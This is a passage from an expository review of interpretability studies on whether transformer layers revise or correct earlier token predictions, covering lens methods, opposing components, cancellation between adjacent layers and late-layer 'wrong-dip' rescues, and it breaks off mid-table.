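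Gupta and colleagues add that an artefact of training should appear at every layer, since they trained each layer's lens with the same loss. That doesn't follow if early states contain less information. Minimising the same loss favours predicting a common token where the states don't distinguish one prompt from another, and a specific token where they do.

A more direct control would be a lens trained on states from the wrong prompts, so that it can learn only the average. Early top tokens that this lens also returns would not be evidence that the model had made a guess. Researchers could also remove the direction for "the" from an early state and check whether the model's later layers respond. Until these tests are done, the safest reading is that early layers hold little information about the final token. Gupta and colleagues' results support that reading well, but they don't show that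 the model first predicts a common token and then corrects it.

### Function words, content words and facts

The same problem affects the finding that some words need fewer layers than others. Gupta and colleagues sorted final predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 prompts for each model and class. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. The order was the same for the last time a word became the top prediction.

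Suppose the lens returned "the" for the first ten layers on every prompt, and the model computed every prediction at layer 11. Predictions of "the" would seem to settle at layer 1 and all others at layer 11, even though the model computed them all at the same layer. Using the last crossing doesn't fix this, because when the final prediction is "the", that token is on top at every layer.

Methods that don't use a trained lens give some evidence that the difference is real. Chen and colleagues show one answer from GPT-OSS-120B in which logit-lens predictions converged early for words such as "and" and "is", but late for numbers after an operator such as "+". *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports on models that apply the same layers repeatedly and stop separately for each token. In a model trained on web text, the average stopping depth was 3.58 for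 spaces and 4.25 for words. Punctuation averaged 4.16, almost as late as words, whereas in Gupta and colleagues' results it settled early, along with function words. Function words probably need less depth, but the 15-layer gap may be an overestimate.

This objection applies less to facts whose answers span several tokens, because the lens rarely defaults to tokens in names. On three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, the model needs little further computation to predict "City". Gupta and colleagues included only answers that the model got right, since it is hard to tell where a wrong answer ends. Every change to the model's final prediction is therefore a change to the correct token, so the sample can't show how often later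 layers make a prediction worse.

### Multiple-choice questions

The tuned lens gives a clearer pattern when the answer must come from a short list. Gupta and colleagues tested the models on four tasks, giving them four worked examples followed by a question. The options are A, B, C and D in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task. The valid options rose to the top ranks within about the first half of the network, and the models chose between them later. On MMLU the leading option kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On sentiment, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

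These switches are closer to revision than a change from "the" to "Rome" is, because both tokens are plausible answers. However, a preference for "positive" on every prompt may again be the lens's default prediction at layers where it can't yet distinguish the prompts.

Gupta and colleagues tested the two phases with activation patching. They saved the residual stream at the answer position of a sentiment prompt and copied it into the same layer and position of a multiple-choice MMLU prompt. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one.

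They then compared the depth of this switch with the layer at which the answer options first fill the top ranks of the tuned lens (the top four for MMLU and the top two for sentiment). The two depths agreed well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B. In that model, the lens ranked "neutral", which wasn't an option, among the top two on the sentiment task, and it sometimes returned a lower-case letter on MMLU. The criterion accepted only the exact options, so it placed the transition too late. Patching still produced a similar switch in Llama 3 8B, which suggests that the criterion failed and the two phases are real.

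The patching result shows that by the middle layers, the state at the answer position determines which set of options the model will use. It doesn't test the later phase, in which the model is thought to choose among them. To test that phase, researchers would have to copy states between two exam questions with different answers and find the depth at which the model starts giving the answer to the question the state came from.

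### Do harder questions take more layers?

Comparing easy and hard versions of the same task avoids some of these problems. If both versions have the same possible answers, a fixed bias in the lens toward certain tokens affects both alike, so it can't easily create a difference between them.

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) did this with short stories about families. A two-step story says that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Longer stories require up to ten steps, but every answer is a single word for a relative. The researchers chose the logit lens to see whether the answer was already readable at a given layer.

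In most of the smaller pretrained models, accuracy under the lens began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In several of the largest, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. Activation patching gave a partly different result. Curth and colleagues changed one family relation and then restored the original state at single positions. Information about the relation generally left its own position at an earlier layer in longer stories. It also reached the final position earlier on average, but this second effect disappeared in a more varied set of stories.

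Training on the task made the difference clearer. When the researchers updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, accuracy rose later in the network for harder stories, especially in the larger models, but the models lost their general ability to write text. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention sublayers, the models kept that ability, but the lens showed little difference between easy and hard stories. Under both kinds of training, patching showed information moving between positions over more layers in longer stories. Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers for harder questions, but the evidence that ordinary pretrained models do so is limited.

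Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, had GPT-2 answer questions from several documents, only one of which was relevant, and varied that document's position in the prompt. Kongmanee used the logit lens to measure the gap between the first layer where the correct token ranked first and the layer from which it stayed first. In the Colosseum example, this gap is two layers. The average gap was largest when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt and smaller when it was at the beginning or end, which Kongmanee interprets as more refinement for text in the middle.

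The gap suggests that the correct token's lead was less secure in those cases. But the gap is the same whether the token loses first place once for six layers or loses and regains it three times in six layers. The correct token was already on top at the start of the gap, so the layers in between replaced a right answer before restoring it, and calling all of this refinement hides that some of the changes made the prediction worse.

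### From changes to corrections

A flip count can show how early the final token becomes readable, and differences between matched prompts can show that some predictions take more layers. The count can't show whether a change is a correction, because it doesn't use the right answer. It can also miss changes in confidence. In protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words, *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that agreement with the final prediction was often fairly high from the early layers on, while the KL divergence from the final distribution fell mainly in later layers.

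One remedy is to count changes from wrong to right (fixes) separately from changes from right to wrong (breaks). *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In the models' later layers, the rate of fixes rose more than the rate of breaks, so the changes improved the predictions overall.

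The figures in *Darkness Visible* can be used for a rough count in an ordinary language model. The tuned lens was right on 9.0% of tokens after the first layer and 39.0% at the end, so fixes outnumbered breaks by 30 per 100 tokens. Adding up the tokens that first became right at each layer shows that about 47% were right at some layer, so about 8 in every 100 were right at some layer but wrong at the end. Some of those were probably right by chance, because the lens returned a common token by default and the text happened to continue with it.

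The choice of lens also affects this count. Over the last layer, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points under the tuned lens and by 4.6 under the logit lens, on the same model and text. Nearly two thirds of the improvement measured with the logit lens was therefore already available to a linear map one layer earlier.

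## Finding the components that oppose an existing prediction

A layer can replace the leading token either by raising another token's score or by lowering the leading token's score. Lowering the leading token's score looks more like rejecting an earlier prediction, so researchers have searched for components that do this. They have found many, as well as neighbouring layers that partly cancel each other, but little evidence that either kind of opposition targets mistakes.

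### Splitting a score into contributions

With the final normalisation held fixed, a feed-forward sublayer's term in a token's score splits further, into one term for each of its thousands of units. Each unit has two learned vectors, a key k(i) and a value v(i). It compares the normalised stream x with its key to get a coefficient, c(i) = f(x · k(i)), where f is a simple nonlinear function. The sublayer then adds

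c(1) v(1) + c(2) v(2) + … + c(n) v(n)

to the stream. If u(t) is the unembedding's vector for token t, then

contribution of unit i to the score of t = c(i) × ( v(i) · u(t) ).

The product v(i) · u(t) is the same on every prompt, but the coefficient depends on the text. Many newer models multiply f(x · k(i)) by a second number computed from the stream, and the resulting coefficient can be negative. A unit with a negative coefficient lowers the scores of the tokens that its value seems to promote. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found negative coefficients in nearly half of the components that carried predictions in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The same calculation works for attention heads.

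A component opposes the leading token if it reduces the logit margin, meaning that it adds less to that token than to its closest rival. A negative contribution to the leading token doesn't by itself show opposition. Suppose Rome leads and Athens is its closest rival. A component that adds −1 to Rome and −3 to Athens lowers Rome's score but widens its lead by 2 points. If a component instead adds 1 to Rome and 4 to Athens, it opposes Rome, because it cuts Rome's lead by 3 even though it raises Rome's score.

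Raw scores are especially misleading when researchers remove components. Removal often shrinks the stream, and the final normalisation then increases the magnitude of every score. In GPT-2, the predicted token's raw score was typically about −78. If all scores grow in magnitude by 10%, a leading token at −78 and a rival at −80 move to −85.8 and −88. The leading token's score falls by 7.8, but its margin grows from 2 to 2.2. In Oskin's removal tests on GPT-2, the raw score and the margin typically moved in opposite directions in 39% of cases.

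The calculation measures only direct effects. If a head lowers Rome's score by changing what a later layer computes, the calculation attributes that effect to the later layer, not the head.

### Compromises in the feed-forward sublayers

The search for opposing components began with Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They proposed that each unit in a feed-forward layer has a key that detects a pattern in the text and a value that raises the probability of the tokens likely to follow. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 units per layer, trained on Wikipedia. For 160 randomly chosen keys, annotators read the 25 training passages that activated each key most and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the passages often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they more often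 shared a topic, such as television shows.

Across all units in layers 1 to 10, the value's top token almost never matched the continuation of the key's strongest trigger. In higher layers it matched at most about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. One unit in layer 15 was a much closer match. Its value ranked "part" first, and 92% of its key's 50 strongest triggers continued with "part", as in "owing in large part".

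Geva and colleagues studied how a sublayer changes the prediction by comparing three tokens on 4,000 new passages. These were the stream's top token before the sublayer, the sublayer's own top token, found by applying the unembedding to its output alone, and the stream's top token after the sublayer. The table shows the possible outcomes with invented tokens.

| Stream before | Sublayer alone | Stream after | How often |
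|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Athens | Rome | The most common outcome |
| Rome | Rome | Rome | Less common |
| Rome | Athens | Paris | Most of the cases where the top token changed |
| Rome | Athens | Athens | Rare |

When the top token changed, the new one was usually a "compromise" that neither the stream nor the sublayer had ranked first. Geva and colleagues suggested that the sublayer might be vetoing the stream's top token by lowering its score, so that another token the stream ranked highly takes its place.

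A compromise doesn't require a veto, however. Suppose the stream gives Rome a score of 5, Athens 4 and "the" 0, and the sublayer adds 0, 2 and 3. The stream's top token was Rome and the sublayer's is "the", but Athens now leads with 6, even though the sublayer didn't lower Rome's score. Adding up the values of a sublayer's units can likewise produce a top token that isn't the top token of any single value. This happened in at least 68% of the passages at every layer.

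In 66 of 100 last-layer compromises examined by hand, the new token was unrelated in meaning to the old one, as in the change from "people" to "same". In the other 34 it was related, as in "later" to "earlier". These changes show that the last layer can still replace a token outright. The analysis did not compare the new tokens with the word that actually came next, so the changes could be improvements or new mistakes.

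### Promotion and elimination

Deciding whether a sublayer vetoes tokens requires measuring its contributions directly, as Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) did in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They used the same 16-layer model and a 24-layer GPT-2, with 2,000 passages from Wikipedia. In each passage they looked for an update that moved the token the model finally predicted into first place for good, and for the update that pushed a leading token furthest down the ranking. For each of these updates, they took the ten units that added the longest vectors and recorded what each contributed to the rising or falling token. The table shows averages over 1,184 to 1,996 updates per row.

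| Model | Token | Highest of the ten contributions | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 24 layers | Rising to first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | Falling from first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Wikipedia model, 16 layers | Rising to first place | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia model, 16 layers | Falling from first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

In GPT-2, the ten units together added about 13 points to a rising token's score and about 1 point to a falling one's. The falling token therefore fell even though these units slightly raised its score, which suggests that other tokens' scores rose more. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward sublayers mostly work by promoting tokens. The result is less clear for the older model, where the mean contributions are close to zero for both kinds of token. In both models, the ten units are also a tiny fraction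 of the sublayer's 4,096 units, and many small negative contributions from the rest could add up to a large one.

In the last few layers, however, some of the strongest units strongly opposed the top-ranked token. Late feed-forward sublayers in Chinchilla 7B, a later DeepMind model, do the same. In the two older models, under 2% of all units made most of the extreme contributions. Some of these units were in the upper layers and promoted rare, unlikely tokens, while others were spread across the network and promoted common words. Both groups were active mainly when the passage had three tokens or fewer, or when the next token was obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

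When the next token is obviously a full stop, the prediction needs no correction, so this opposition probably has another purpose. Geva and colleagues proposed that the units promoting rare tokens pass the prediction along without changing which tokens rank highest. Raising the scores of unlikely tokens while lowering the score of the top token would also make the model less confident.

### Opposing contributions in newer models

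Oskin extended the accounting to all the units, and to attention, in 18 models. Oskin trained six of them, each with 12 layers, using the GPT-2 small design. The other twelve were released models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Each feed-forward unit counted as one component, as did each channel of an attention head (one entry of the vector the head collects). GPT-2 small has 46,080 of these components.

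The contributions to a predicted token largely cancelled out. Across the 18 models, the negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. At that ratio, a net of 10 points means the components pushed the token up by 80 and down by 70, so the negative total is about 88% of the positive total. In Oskin's main model, the negative total was 20 times the net, or about 95% of the positive total. The paper's abstract compares the negative total with "the mass carrying" the prediction, which is easy to misread as the positive total instead of the net.

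Because so many contributions cancel out, the number of components that seem to matter depends on whether signs are counted. In the main model, the 53 components that most strongly supported the prediction were enough to reach 90% of the net total. With signs ignored, 23,971 components were needed to reach 90% of the total.

To test whether the opposing components suppress particular tokens, Oskin looked for pairs of passages that share their last four tokens but lead the model to confidently predict different next tokens. For example, two passages might both end in "and then flew to", but the earlier text points to Rome in one and Athens in the other. In the passage where the model predicts Athens, a component that suppresses Rome should lower Rome's score more than the scores of other tokens.

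Tests on 100 pairs in each of six models showed little sign of this. The losing token's net contribution stayed positive on at least 95% of pairs. The 16 components that supported it most strongly still contributed roughly half to three quarters as much as they did in the passage where it won. The winning token led because the components supporting it were more active.

The opposition to the loser was also typical. It equaled 86% to 96% of the loser's support, depending on the model, and was within two percentage points of the figure for another token drawn from the model's top fifty. When Oskin removed the eight components that most lowered the loser's score, that score rose by about as much as the other token's score did after the removal of the eight components that most lowered it.

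This is good evidence against a large group of components that directly lower the scores of specific tokens at the output, and it agrees with the earlier result that tokens mostly lose their lead because other tokens overtake them. It doesn't rule out rejection at an intermediate layer, where a component could prevent later layers from raising Rome's score without directly lowering that score itself.

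Much of the opposition doesn't depend on the prompt. Oskin split each component's coefficient into its average over positions and the deviation from that average. The average accounted for about three quarters of the contributions for and against the prediction in the main model, half in GPT-2, and a quarter in Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. A sublayer's output bias is an even simpler case, because it adds the same vector at every position. The formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes this bias as a separate term.

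Constant contributions like these can be mistaken for active rejection of a token. In one of Oskin's trained models, the losing token's net contribution was negative on 39% of pairs, but four attention channels in an early layer were adding almost the same large vectors at every position. After Oskin subtracted each component's average, the share fell to 3%. In the other models, subtracting the averages barely changed how the losing token compared with other tokens.

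### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

Components can also oppose each other without any reference to a particular token. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the stream. If F(l) is everything that layer l adds at one position, their measure is

cosine similarity of F(l) and F(l+1).

This differs from the comparison in Llama 3.1 70B described earlier, which set each layer's addition against the whole stream.

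They averaged the measure over about 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia-based text. Neighbouring layers opposed each other in five of the seven model families tested: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The average was about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. The effect was clearest in the first two thirds of each network. Layers further apart mostly added vectors that were unrelated or reinforced each other.

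If two layers' additions have the same length and a cosine similarity of −0.2, the later addition cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The canceling part accounts for only 4% of the later addition's squared length, so most of that addition is orthogonal to the earlier one.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason. GPT-2 and Phi-3 randomly switch off parts of each sublayer's output during training, which makes the vector to be cancelled unreliable, so precise cancellation may be hard to learn. Since GPT-2 doesn't show the effect, we can't use results on it to determine what this opposition does in other models.

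The opposition between the two layers is unlikely to be due to chance. Cosine similarities between random vectors with 4,096 entries have a standard deviation of about 0.016. Real layer outputs are less varied than random vectors, so the researchers also compared one layer's addition at one token with the next layer's addition at a different token. These similarities averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. This control is also evidence against a constant offset, because if the two layers added the same pair of opposite vectors at every token, the opposition would still have appeared when comparing different tokens.

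The effect develops during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through, began to appear in the middle layers at 21%, and then spread and grew stronger. The pattern was similar in two OLMo 2 models. So neither the architecture alone nor later training to follow instructions produces the effect.

### Which tokens it affects

To compare tokens, Patrawala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write answers to 100 requests and counted, at each token, the pairs of neighbouring layers with a similarity below −0.1. A newline averaged 12.4 such pairs and the word "sustainability" 7.6. Numbers, dates, brackets and punctuation tended to have more of these pairs, while many ordinary words had fewer. The marker at the start of the text had none.

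They propose that the effect is strongest where a token's meaning depends on context. A digit group such as "202" means little without the digits around it, and models may use punctuation to collect information about the preceding sentence. In long Wikipedia documents, the number of opposing pairs rose by about one for every additional 1,000 tokens of context, which fits this account.

The evidence on dates may amount to a single observation. "Jul" appeared exactly 100 times and had exactly 14 opposing pairs each time, probably because the same header, with the same date, preceded all 100 answers. The figures for newlines and numbers vary across occurrences and are more informative, but they don't show that the model had made a mistake at those tokens.

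### How a layer responds to the one before it

Two layers could oppose each other because both respond to something earlier in the stream. To test for a direct link, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of the earlier layer's addition and measured the later layer's response:

input to the later layer = stream before the earlier layer + (1 + α) F(l).

Setting α to 1 doubles the earlier addition, and setting it to −1 removes it. The opposition grew roughly in proportion to α. When the earlier addition was removed, the later layer often added something in the same direction instead, especially early in the network. This resembles self-repair, although removal also puts the model in a state that would not normally occur.

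The experiment shows that the later layer responds to the earlier one's addition, but not that the response depends on whether the addition was right. A layer that always removed a fixed share of certain directions would produce the same nearly straight line.

The next experiment asked whether the later layer shrinks everything equally. From the later layer's own Jacobian, Patrawala and colleagues obtained 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, each with a number λ that applies to small changes:

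change in the layer's addition along a direction = λ × change in its input along that direction.

If λ is −1, the layer removes the whole change along that direction. If λ is 0, it leaves the change as it is, and if λ is 0.5, it increases the change by half.

The analysis covered the 50 directions in which the earlier layer's addition was strongest, in 50 cases with opposition and 50 without. Without opposition, the values clustered around 0. With opposition, they clustered around −1, where the later layer removed content, and around 0.5, where it reinforced content. This split rules out uniform shrinking, at least in those directions, which account for a little over 15% of the variance in the earlier addition.

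The removed part is not especially small. Patrawala and colleagues described a small corrected subspace (a limited set of directions) in their 2025 conference abstract. But in the 2026 version they call the reinforced set smaller, and about 3,000 of the 4,096 values of λ are negative.

A value of −1 can also arise when a layer moves information instead of discarding it. Suppose the stream stores "Italy" along one direction, and the next layer subtracts it there and adds it along a perpendicular one. The change along the original direction is −1, but "Italy" is still in the stream. To tell removal from relocation, researchers would have to check whether the information can still be recovered after that layer and whether the model still uses it.

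Some evidence suggests that layers do a lot of this kind of reorganising. In Oskin's main model, a single linear map per layer, the same for every prompt, accounted for 74% of the length of a typical layer's update. A pure rotation, which loses no information, accounted for 63%. When Oskin replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction, the model still chose the same token in a median of 92% of cases. But this model uses GPT-2's design, in which neighbouring layers don't show the opposition. The result therefore makes relocation plausible but doesn't show that it explains the effect in Llama.

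### Does opposition amount to correction?

Patrawala and colleagues interpret their results as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer adds several candidate features and the next uses more context to remove the wrong ones. In "1,808,202", a layer might respond to "202" by adding features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the first two. This interpretation fits the selective cancellation and the larger effect in long contexts. They did not test it directly, and several other explanations fit some of the same results.

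One possible explanation is that opposing contributions calibrate confidence. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to its top token on a set of prompts where that token is right only 90% of the time, and assigns the remaining 1% to a single alternative that is right otherwise. Its average loss is about 0.68 bits. Lowering the top token's probability to 90% reduces the loss to 0.47 bits without changing which token ranks first on any prompt. Training would therefore reward a late component that always opposes the top token. This explanation fits the last layers of GPT-2, where the opposition appeared on easy predictions, better than it fits the early and middle layers of Llama.

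Another possible explanation is that layers clear space in the residual stream by removing content that later layers no longer need. Patrawala and colleagues point out that the timing is a problem for this explanation. Any later layer could do the clearing, but most of the cancellation happens in the next layer, so only one layer can use the content before it is removed.

Compensation for overshooting is another possible explanation, but two findings count against it. Normalising a sublayer's input removes information about the stream's length, so the sublayer might add too much and the next layer might then remove some of it. But the opposition persists in Gemma 2, which also normalises each sublayer's output, and in OLMo 2, which normalises only the output. Correcting for overshooting would also produce uniform shrinking, which the two clusters of λ contradict.

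A constant offset explains part of the opposition to token scores in Oskin's models, but the test with mismatched tokens makes it unlikely that the offset causes the cancellation between neighbouring layers.

These explanations make different predictions about when opposition should be strongest and what should happen if researchers block it.

| Explanation | Where opposition should be strongest | Expected effect of blocking it |
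|---|---|---|
| Correction | On candidates that the context rules out | More wrong answers |
| Calibration | On overconfident predictions, including correct ones | Mostly the same top tokens, but too much confidence |
| Clearing space | On content that later layers no longer use | Interference with content that later layers add |
| Relocation | On content that reappears in another direction | Duplicate copies in the old and new directions |
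| Constant offset | Equally strong on every prompt | Almost none, if the average opposing vector stays in place |

Pairs of passages like Oskin's would allow a direct test of propose-and-reject. Researchers could find a feature that one layer adds in both passages but that the context supports in only one, and check whether the next layer cancels it more strongly where the context doesn't support it. They could then restore the cancelled part and count new errors separately from changes in confidence. Adding a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction would show how much of the damage comes from merely disturbing the residual stream. If the next layer cancelled the feature equally in both passages, propose-and-reject would be wrong for that feature, even if the cosine similarity were strongly negative.

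## Testing whether late layers rescue a wrong answer

The clearest case of revision would be a model whose middle layers favour a wrong answer and whose late layers reverse it. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) reports this pattern and calls the temporary preference for the wrong answer a "wrong-dip". Deng also found that the size of the dip predicts which answers fail when the late layers are removed or damaged. However, part of that prediction follows from how Deng defines the dip. Other experiments have also found late layers turning right answers into wrong ones.

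### Measuring the wrong-dip

Deng wrote 278 pairs of short contexts. Both contexts in a pair have the same two candidate answers, and they differ only in a word or phrase, such as "not", that reverses which one is right. An invented example is "The Colosseum is open today, so its gates are" and "The Colosseum is not open today, so its gates are", with the candidates "open" and "shut".

At each layer l, the logit lens gives a margin for each context:

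M(l) = score of "open" − score of "shut".

Deng then subtracts one context's margin from the other's:

D(l) = M(l) without "not" − M(l) with "not".

If "not" has the right effect, D should be positive at the end. The table shows invented values.

| Depth | Margin without "not" | Margin with "not" | Difference D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 80% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
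| 100% | 5 | −1 | 6 |

The wrong-dip is the furthest D gets from zero while its sign is opposite to that of its final value, measured between 25% and 90% of the way through the network. Here it is 2. Deng also records the last depth at which D has that opposite sign, which here is 60%.

Taking the difference cancels any bias toward one word that is the same on every prompt. For example, because "open" is a more common word than "shut", the lens at some layer might score it 2 points higher on every prompt. This would add 2 to both margins and leave D unchanged. But the subtraction doesn't correct for drift. If the middle layers store the effect of "not" along a direction that the unembedding converts to logits with the wrong sign, D will be negative even though the model has represented the negation correctly.

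Noise can also produce a dip, because the measure picks the most extreme of many layers. In a 28-layer model, the window covers about 18 layers, and the largest of 18 independent random values is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so noise inflates the dip by less than this, but an average dip above zero is still weak evidence of a wrong preference.

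### A correct difference with a wrong answer

The lens can be right in one of the two contexts even when D is negative. At 60% depth in the example, it favours "open" in both, which is right for the first. D is negative because adding "not" has wrongly made "open" more likely.

A positive D at the end doesn't guarantee right answers either. If the final margin with "not" were 1 instead of −1, the model would predict that a closed monument's gates are open, but D would be 4, so the pair would count as correct. By this standard, the models in Deng's comparison got at least 97% of pairs right.

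In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and its positive counterpart. Adding "not" moved the margin in the right direction on 95% to 98% of pairs, but the models preferred the right answer on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts. Some rescues in Deng's data may therefore end with a wrong answer in one of the two contexts.

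### Checking the dip without the logit lens

Deng repeated the measurement with two tuned lenses. The dip shrank with a lens trained on text similar to the pairs and returned with one trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned to correct the dip itself. This is plausible, since a tuned lens can return an answer before the model has computed it. But the result would be the same if the middle layers already held the right answer in a form that only a lens trained on similar text could decode.

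As a stronger check, Deng copied the middle-layer state from each context into a neutral prompt and let the model's own later layers process it. In the Qwen2.5 models, the transplanted states still shifted the output towards the wrong answer. In Llama-3-8B, this test gave a dip of only 0.023, compared with 0.72 under the logit lens. Nearly all of Llama's apparent dip was therefore an artefact of the lens, and Deng relies on the transplant test to compare model families.

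Even in Qwen, the transplant dips are modest, averaging 0.16 on negation for Qwen2.5-7B. If this is in logits, as the definition of D suggests, adding "not" shifted the odds between the two answers by about 17% in the wrong direction. Individual pairs may have much larger dips, but the average fits a slight lean toward the wrong answer better than a firm prediction of it.

The transplant test also doesn't show what the model would have output if it had stopped at the middle layer. Later layers can still attend to "not" and the rest of the sentence in the original prompt, but not in the neutral one. Suppose that at some layer, attention heads copy "open" more strongly in the negated context, and the information that it is negated arrives one layer later. The transplanted state would then produce "open", even though "open" was only an intermediate step toward the answer, as "Mars" was for "red".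 Missing information alone would give a D of zero, so the negative values show that the negation has some effect on the state, but not that later layers overturn an answer the model had already computed.

Transplanting a late state between two versions of the same question would keep more of the context in place. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses this design to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. It copies a late state from the plain question into the version that includes an opinion, and vice versa.

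### Removing the late layers

If late layers rescue wrong answers, weakening them should cause errors mainly on pairs with large dips. Deng multiplied everything that the last 15% of layers add to the stream by a factor between 1 and 0. At 0, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. But the final sign of D flipped for 11.0% of the pairs in the third with the largest dips, and for none in the third with the smallest.

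The contrast was larger on another 200 pairs that tested whether the model could keep track of who did what to whom. In Qwen2.5-7B, 29.3% of the high-dip pairs flipped, compared with 3.4% of the low-dip pairs. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 6.7% and 0%.

These results show how a small change in overall accuracy can hide a concentrated effect. However, they are weaker evidence for rescue than they seem, because zeroing the last 15% of layers gives exactly the logit lens's readout at 85% depth. A pair flips if D has the wrong sign at that depth. The window for measuring dips extends to 90%, so every pair that flips has a dip by definition.

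This objection assumes that Deng sorted the pairs by their logit-lens dips, as the values in a related test suggest. When Deng deleted late layers making up an eighth of the network, the pairs that flipped in Llama-3-8B had an average dip of 1.94, and the others averaged 0.62. Both figures are far above the 0.023 from the transplant test. In Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 1.22 and 0.43. If the deleted layers were the last ones, these results also follow partly from the definition.

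The experiment does show that few negation pairs need the last 15% of layers to get the sign of D right. Any reversal usually happens before those layers.

### Compression and quantisation

Low-rank compression gives a fairer test because it damages the late layers without removing them. It approximates each weight matrix by keeping only its strongest directions. When Deng compressed the late feed-forward sublayers of three small Qwen2.5 models, high-dip pairs were three to seven times as likely to flip as low-dip pairs (p-values of 0.0016 to 0.081). When the middle layers were compressed instead, flips had no clear relationship with the dip (p-values of 0.14 to 0.20).

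Under quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits throughout the network, the dip had no clear relationship with which answers flipped either. The size of the final margin predicted those flips better. If dips only marked pairs that are difficult for the model, they should have predicted failures under quantisation too. This contrast is the best evidence that the dip contains specific information about how the model reaches its answer.

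Deng also removed half of the feed-forward units from middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the flips again occurred mainly on high-dip pairs. The late layers were intact, so the loss of a late rescue can't fully explain this pattern.

Deng's training experiments raise another difficulty. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on right answers, with or without a penalty for favouring the wrong answer in the middle layers. The table shows the results on 240 new test items.

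| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Transplant dip | Accuracy after compressing late layers | Accuracy after compressing middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.230 | 93.8% | 69.6% |
| Trained on right answers | 0.378 | 99.9% | 87.2% |
| Trained with the added penalty | 0.068 | 100% | 94.3% |

Training on right answers alone made the dip larger, yet the model became more robust to compression of its late layers. If a larger dip meant greater dependence on a fragile late correction, the model should have become less robust. The penalty improved robustness to middle-layer compression, and the improvement was significant in two of three training runs. Reducing the dip may therefore help, but models with larger dips are not always more fragile.

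### Differences between model families

Deng compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. This training barely changed the transplant dip in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but increased it by 0.14 to 0.18 in the four sizes from 3 to 32 billion. The dip increased by 0.058 in Mistral-7B and decreased by 0.028 in Llama-3-8B. In the newer Qwen3-8B, it decreased by 0.031, but this change was not statistically significant.

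The decrease in Llama is also uncertain, because its p-value of about 0.02 would not pass a standard correction for the nine comparisons. The increase in the larger Qwen2.5 models is much better supported. Llama did about as well as Qwen on the pairs with almost no transplant dip, so a model can reach the right answer without first leaning towards the wrong one.

### Late layers that make answers worse

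*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) reported the opposite pattern earlier. The researchers gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to classify. In some prompts every label was wrong in a consistent way, for example with all positive reviews marked "negative" and all negative ones "positive". The researchers read out predictions with the logit lens and adjusted them for each model's general preference for certain labels.

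Right and wrong examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers. The accuracies diverged at a certain depth, between layers 13 and 14 in the 28-layer GPT-J. Accuracy with wrong examples then fell in later layers, which Halawi and colleagues call "overthinking". The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets with the full model and with the late layers set to zero.

| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, late layers removed | Right examples, full model | Right examples, late layers removed |
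|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

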